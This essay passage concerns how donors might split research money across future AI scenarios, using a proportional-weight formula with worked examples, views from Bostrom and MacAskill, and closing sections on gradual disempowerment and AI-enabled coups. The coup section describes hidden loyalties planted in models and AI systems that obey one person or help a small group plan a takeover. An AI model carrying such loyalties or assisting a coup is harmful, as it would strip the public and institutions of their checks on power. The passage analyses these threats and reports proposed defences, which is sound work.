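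Under one common assumption about diminishing returns, this rule also leads to proportional shares. Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people often don't know how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds the same amount to the chance of success. Returns are logarithmic, so the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total spent on the problem.

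Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of scenario *i*, meaning its probability times its stakes times its tractability, and let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the money spent on it. The aim is to make

Σ*w<sub>i</sub>* ln *x<sub>i</sub>*

as large as possible with a fixed budget *B*. An extra dollar for scenario *i* adds about *w<sub>i</sub>*/*x<sub>i</sub>*. If that figure is higher for one scenario than for another, moving money to the one with the higher figure does some good. The best allocation therefore makes it equal everywhere, which gives

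*x<sub>i</sub>* = *B* × *w<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>j</sub>*.

Each scenario's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight. If all scenarios have the same stakes and tractability, this is Hanson's rule without the kicker. Letting the stakes differ adds a kicker, but a much bigger one than he seems to have wanted, since a scenario with 100 times the stakes of an otherwise identical one gets 100 times the money.

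The table shows weights for two scenarios, a takeover by misaligned AI and the mistreatment of digital minds. Each weight is probability × stakes × tractability. Every input is assumed, and the units for stakes and tractability are arbitrary.

| Assumed case | Weight of takeover | Weight of mistreatment | Budget shares |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Starting point | 10% × 100 × 1 = 10 | 40% × 10 × 0.5 = 2 | 83% / 17% |
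| Takeover half as likely | 5% × 100 × 1 = 5 | 40% × 10 × 0.5 = 2 | 71% / 29% |
| Mistreatment four times as tractable | 10% × 100 × 1 = 10 | 40% × 10 × 2 = 8 | 56% / 44% |
| Both changes | 5% × 100 × 1 = 5 | 40% × 10 × 2 = 8 | 38% / 62% |

Halving the probability of a takeover moves about 12% of the budget, and making work on mistreatment four times as tractable moves about 28%. Together, the two changes reverse the order. Informed people disagree about such inputs by more than this, so a foundation can't use the formula to determine the right split. But it can use the formula to work out what someone has to believe to defend a very unequal split. For mistreatment to deserve only 1% of the budget, its weight would have to be about a twentieth of the assumed starting value.

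The formula applies to everyone's combined spending, so a single donor should not divide their own money by its shares. Suppose other people have spent $99 million on takeover and $1 million on mistreatment. With the starting weights, the next dollar does about 20 times as much good on mistreatment (2/1 against 10/99). A new donor should give only to mistreatment until total spending on it reaches nearly $20 million.

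The best division of attention depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. Hanson originally argued that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities, because the first people to study a scenario find the easy results. He withdrew this claim in a note added to his post, after Owen Cotton-Barratt reminded him that logarithmic returns make the best shares proportional to the probabilities. Anders Sandberg's reply to Hanson, *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, assumes that benefits grow with the square root of effort. These returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones, and they make the best shares proportional to the squares of the weights. Takeover would then get 96% of the budget at the starting point instead of 83%. Hanson's original claim would be right only if returns diminished faster than logarithmically.

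### What the formula omits

The formula ignores deadlines. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Only people who start soon can help with the early problem, while many more will have time to work on the later one, so each person working on the early problem matters more. He used median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, who thought that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, and that the later problem would eventually get 10 times as much work. By these guesses, an extra hour on the early problem is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as an hour on the later one.

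In Cotton-Barratt's other model, where work done today attracts more work in future, the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was somewhere between them. People's guesses varied so much that one person's numbers could reverse another's conclusion. Still, he suspected that early scenarios get too little work, because people don't want to look silly. A researcher who spends 20 years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will probably seem to have wasted that time.

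The formula also treats scenarios as independent. If general AI comes first, it could finish a human emulation soon after or make one pointless. Some research is also useful in several futures. A reliable way to read a model's internal states might reveal both hidden goals and signs of distress, but neither scenario's weight would include the benefit to the other.

The formula gives some money to any scenario with a positive weight, but some research brings a danger nearer, as critics say brain mapping does. Work that does more harm than good should get no money, however important the scenario. It may also be better to give nothing to a scenario whose share falls below some minimum, since $500, for example, won't pay for a researcher.

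Finally, the formula assumes the probabilities are known. Learning that a scenario is very unlikely frees its money for other scenarios, so some of the budget should go to estimating the probabilities. Sandberg's simulations suggest that this share should usually be small. If people's estimates are pure noise, spreading money evenly works best. With two scenarios and perfect knowledge of their probabilities, the best allocation scores about 0.8 on his scale, compared with 0.71 for an even split. Spending a quarter of the budget to learn the probabilities would therefore use up the whole gain, even if the resulting estimates were perfect.

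Investigating first is worthwhile when it is cheap, as with the scientific review of molecular manufacturing that Drexler asked for. When it is expensive, Sandberg would skip it and go straight to studying the scenarios. He agrees with Hanson that people should stop concentrating on their favourites, because there are so many scenarios and forecasting soon brings diminishing returns.

### Bostrom's case for preventing existential catastrophe

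Very large stakes can outweigh everything else in the formula. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the stakes of existential catastrophe are large enough to do so. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If a billion people live on it at any one time, each for about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, even if nobody settles space or runs people as software. Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to benefit humanity in general should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

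As with grey goo, the stakes are so large that almost any guess about the risk justifies some spending, and nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 100 million. Defenders of Bostrom's view can reply that they don't need such tiny probabilities, because if the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is even a few per cent, and useful work could noticeably reduce it, the lives of people already born would justify a lot of spending. This is a good reply for AI risk, but an argument based on people already born doesn't show that existential risk matters more than everything else.

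Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives also does little to settle how to divide money among existential risks. When two dangers would both end humanity, the same number of lives is at stake, so the choice between them depends only on probability and tractability. His argument favours work on misaligned superintelligence over work on road safety, but not over work on preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone.

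Hanson disputes that AI is special even in its stakes. When an interviewer mentioned the idea that AI may be the only known danger that could destroy all value, Hanson called it hyperbole, because anything that kills everyone destroys all the value that humans would have produced. He also pointed out that human values have changed enormously and could drift just as far again without AI. But this second point makes AI less distinctive by making futures without AI look worse, so someone who accepted it might want to spend more on guiding human values rather than less on AI.

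### MacAskill's case for improving the futures in which people survive

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks donors should give more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. His *Better Futures* essays, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, calculate the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive. Suppose survival has an 80% chance and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, to 80%. On these assumptions, the poor quality of the surviving future is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

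MacAskill also thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is more neglected than preventing extinction. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so governments and companies have their own reasons to prevent extinction. Far fewer people are trying to make those futures much better than tolerable, and some of their flaws may not bother the people living in them. For example, a rich and peaceful society could still treat billions of digital minds badly.

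MacAskill differs from Bostrom partly in emphasis. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already includes some futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill adds that a future could lose most of its value without any event that people at the time would call a catastrophe.

Critics can fairly object that the factor of 36 measures only the size of the problem. If a dollar makes 36 times less progress on improving a surviving future than on preventing extinction, the two should get the same budget. The gap in tractability could easily be that large, because extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a moral reform, and few people in 1500 could have predicted which reforms would last.

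MacAskill answers that advanced AI could make political arrangements far more durable than ever before. Leaders could order AI systems to enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first groups to claim resources in space might keep them. If so, the coming decades could settle questions that would otherwise stay open for centuries. This would make it easier to improve the future now than in 1500, but only if someone can influence those decisions for the better. A reformer with mistaken values could also make those values permanent.

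### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

People could also lose control of the future even if no AI system seizes it. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's move into AI risk, wrote in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* that many questions about how advanced AI might go well or badly had received almost no attention, though misalignment remained his main focus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings among the "grand challenges" that could follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. It argues that people can't always leave these problems for later AI systems to solve, because some decisions will be hard to reverse.

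*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow version of this loss. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to take some account of what people want. If AI does the work, produces the tax revenue and defends the state, that pressure weakens. Each step could look sensible, since a company that replaces its managers with better and cheaper AI will beat one that doesn't. This requires no rebellion and no single system with bad goals. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

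One objection is that people would see this happening and use their own AI systems to resist. If the systems did what their users wanted, they could warn voters, negotiate for workers and expose officials who ignored the public. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient systems are not enough, because competition pushes institutions to hand decisions to AI even when the people inside them would prefer not to. A government funded by AI revenue may also neglect its voters, as some governments funded by oil do. The analogy also shows a limit to the argument, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy.

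In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. Replacing them with AI systems could remove this protection. A head of state might deploy military systems that obey one person, or a company executive might build a hidden loyalty into models that governments later buy. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful systems among institutions that can check one another.

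Sceptics can point out that coups are rare in rich, long-established democracies, where courts, legislatures and the press stand in the way. Davidson and colleagues would answer that these institutions depend on people's cooperation. A court order restrains a president only if officials and soldiers carry it out, so the historical record may be a poor guide to a state that no longer needs those officials and soldiers. Coups are also easier to act against than gradual disempowerment. An army can refuse to buy weapons that obey one person, but no single purchasing decision or law would stop thousands of companies from replacing their staff.

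It is less certain that coups are still neglected, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's track on concentrated power did so well in 2026. An extra dollar for work on coups probably does less good now than when Davidson and colleagues published their paper. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable source of money, and the formula would favour it over coups if the two had equal weights.
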